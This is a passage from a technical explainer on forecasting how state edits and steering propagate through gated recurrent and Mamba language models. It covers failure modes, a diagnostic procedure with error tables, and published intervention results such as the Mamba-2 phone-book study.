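Gates that depend on the state have returned in large language models. Danieli and colleagues trained GRU and LSTM models with 7 billion parameters, with perplexities of 9.19 and 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba-2. To make this practical, they simplified the weights so that the coordinates of the state don't mix within a layer. Each gate still depends on the state, but only through its own coordinate (in the LSTM, its own pair of cell and hidden values).

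Their training method could also be used to repair a first-order forecast. It uses Newton's method to compute the states for a whole text at once. It starts with a guess for all the states, linearises the network around that guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence, and repeats from the improved guess. If the first guess is the unchanged run and the starting state contains an edit, the first pass gives exactly the first-order forecast. Later passes update the slopes to match the edited run.

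One pass is enough for a layer that is linear in its state, such as Mamba's. Danieli and colleagues report that three were enough for their GRU and LSTM in all cases, but they were computing ordinary runs rather than the effects of edits, and in the worst case the method needs as many passes as there are tokens. The number of passes also depends on the linearisation. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that a version that assumes every change persists at full strength needed nearly one pass per token on a GRU. Repeated passes take more compute than rerunning the network, but the number needed would be a useful measure of how nonlinear an edit's effect is.

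### Failures that come from elsewhere

Normalisation can make a linear forecast inaccurate even when no gate changes, especially when steering is strong. In the earlier example with two channels that hold 3 and 4, adding 10 to the first gives normalised outputs of 1.35 and 0.42, and adding 100 gives 1.41 and 0.05. At that point the steered channel is close to its maximum, and the extra strength has mostly reduced the other channel.

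A large edit can also push a network into the region that leads to a different stable state. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) defines an excitability threshold as the distance from a stable state to the nearest point in that region. An edit smaller than this threshold fades whatever its direction, but a larger one may have a permanent effect, depending on its direction.

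*Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) locates such boundaries by training a network to compute a function that is zero exactly on them. It then uses the function to design the smallest push that moves a state across a boundary. The largest recurrent networks it tested had 64 dimensions, far fewer than a language model's state has. In a Mamba layer with the text held fixed, no such boundary exists, because the difference between any two states only shrinks.

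During free generation, the recorded gates stop applying once the edit changes a token. Comparing the predicted change in the gap between the top two logits with the gap itself at least shows when this might happen. If the gap is 0.3 and is predicted to shrink by 0.25, give or take 0.1, the model could choose either token.

### Finding the cause of a wrong forecast

The failures show up differently, so a few extra runs can usually distinguish them. All runs should use a fixed text at first. It helps to compare the forecast with the rerun in the edited layer's state first, then in that layer's output, the layers above and the final logits. Checking the forecast against an unedited run can't replace this comparison, since the linear models of brain activity tracked undisturbed recordings well but were less accurate under stimulation.

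Start by varying the size and sign of the intervention. In the ten-step example, where the frozen-gate forecast always predicts a change of zero, this gives:

| Change in the gate's input | Measured effect | First-order forecast | Error of the first-order forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| −1 | −0.22 | −0.15 | 0.07 |
| −2 | −0.55 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| −4 | −0.83 | −0.60 | 0.23 |
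| +2 | +0.14 | +0.30 | 0.16 |

Halving the change from −1 to −0.5 cuts the first-order error to about a quarter, which usually means the forecast has the right slopes and is missing only the higher-order terms. The frozen-gate error, which here equals the measured effect, falls only to about 40% of its value at −1. That error stops growing at −4 because the stored value is almost gone. If an error stays near zero and then jumps when the change reaches a certain size, the cause is probably a saturated gate, a boundary between stable states or, in free generation, a changed token.

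The next comparison needs a frozen run, in which the experimenter applies the intervention to the real model but forces every gate to its recorded value. It splits the error in two:

```
full run − forecast  =  (full run − frozen run)  +  (frozen run − forecast)
```

The first bracket is the effect of the gates' response. If the forecast is linear with frozen gates, the second bracket contains all other nonlinear effects, such as those of normalisation and activation functions. Unfreezing the gates layer by layer, or unfreezing only the step sizes, can then show where the gates' response comes from.

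However, the effects of freezing different parts don't necessarily add up to the whole response. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used a similar test on a transformer that has to name the right person in a sentence. It removed one set of attention heads, then froze eight others at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. Freezing the eight heads that its method picked as backups lowered the model's margin for the right name by 0.90. Freezing eight heads picked by a different method lowered it by 1.97, but the paper doesn't treat the larger drop as evidence that those heads were better identified, and it warns against reading such figures as shares of the total.

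Testing interventions in pairs shows whether they interact. The interaction is the effect of both together minus the two separate effects, and in Song and colleagues' example it is 0.12 − 0.81 − 0 = −0.69. If the interaction disappears when the pair is tested again with the gates frozen, it came from the gates. Otherwise, normalisation or another nonlinearity is responsible.

The same steps should be repeated in other texts and at other positions, with the forecast recomputed from each new unchanged run. If the recomputed forecast works but the one carried over from the old text fails, the mechanism is right and the old gate values don't fit the new text. If even the recomputed forecast fails, but only in some texts, the gates there are probably responding more strongly or starting closer to saturation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes a control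 that scrambles a perturbation so that it keeps its size at every token but loses its relation to what the block computed. If the scrambled version causes just as large an error, the error comes from the size of the edit, and its direction hardly matters.

| Pattern of error | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The frozen-gate forecast is wrong, but the first-order forecast is right for small edits | The gates respond smoothly |
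| Both forecasts agree and fail only for large edits | A saturated gate has moved, or the state has crossed a boundary |
| The ratio of measured to predicted effect changes steadily with every token | Small gate errors are compounding |
| Single edits come out right and pairs come out wrong | One edit changes how the model keeps or scales the other |
| The frozen run also disagrees with the forecast | Normalisation or an activation function |
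| The runs stay apart on the same text after the forecast has reached zero | Another stable state, or a gate that has closed on different content |
| The error disappears when the text is fixed | A changed output token |

### What has been measured on trained language models

Nobody seems to have published this full comparison on a trained language model, with both forecasts, a range of edit sizes, pairs of edits and several contexts. Jiang and Zhang varied the context most widely, with 6,048 combinations of model, intervention, layers, channels and text, but they measured effects without forecasting them. Bhattacharya used runs with frozen signals to study which modes a layer uses.

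The closest test comes from Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters, a name to look up and then a long phone book. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

We can treat adding the word as the intervention. Yarden and colleagues ran the marked prompt but gave the ten digits of the right phone number their step sizes from the unmarked prompt. Accuracy fell to the unmarked level, so a forecast that froze those step sizes would have missed nearly the whole benefit. Putting the marked prompt's step sizes into the unmarked run raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Multiplying the ten digits' step sizes by a constant could take accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

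This is strong evidence that the gates' response can account for most of an intervention's effect. Yarden and colleagues didn't compute a first-order forecast, so we don't know how well one would have done. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the state changed, because a small shift can turn a wrong digit into a right one.

Depending on the context, freezing the gates may do almost no harm or ruin the prediction. Jiang and Zhang found that altering the step sizes of certain Mamba-2 heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, which looks at odds with the result above. But one of their main interventions removed only the part of the step size that depends on the input, so those heads kept writing at a constant rate. They also measured the loss on ordinary text, at line breaks and just after the start, where little depends on storing ten particular tokens.

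Yarden and colleagues also found that the gates respond late. In the unmarked prompt, a simple classifier needed nearly ten layers before it could tell from a token's representation that the token belonged to the right entry, and the gates took several more layers to reflect this. If other changes behave similarly, a frozen-gate forecast could stay accurate for several layers above an edit and fail only higher up. One could check this with the same phone books by adding a vector at the right entry, recording the step sizes in every layer, and finding the first layer where the frozen run and the full run diverge.
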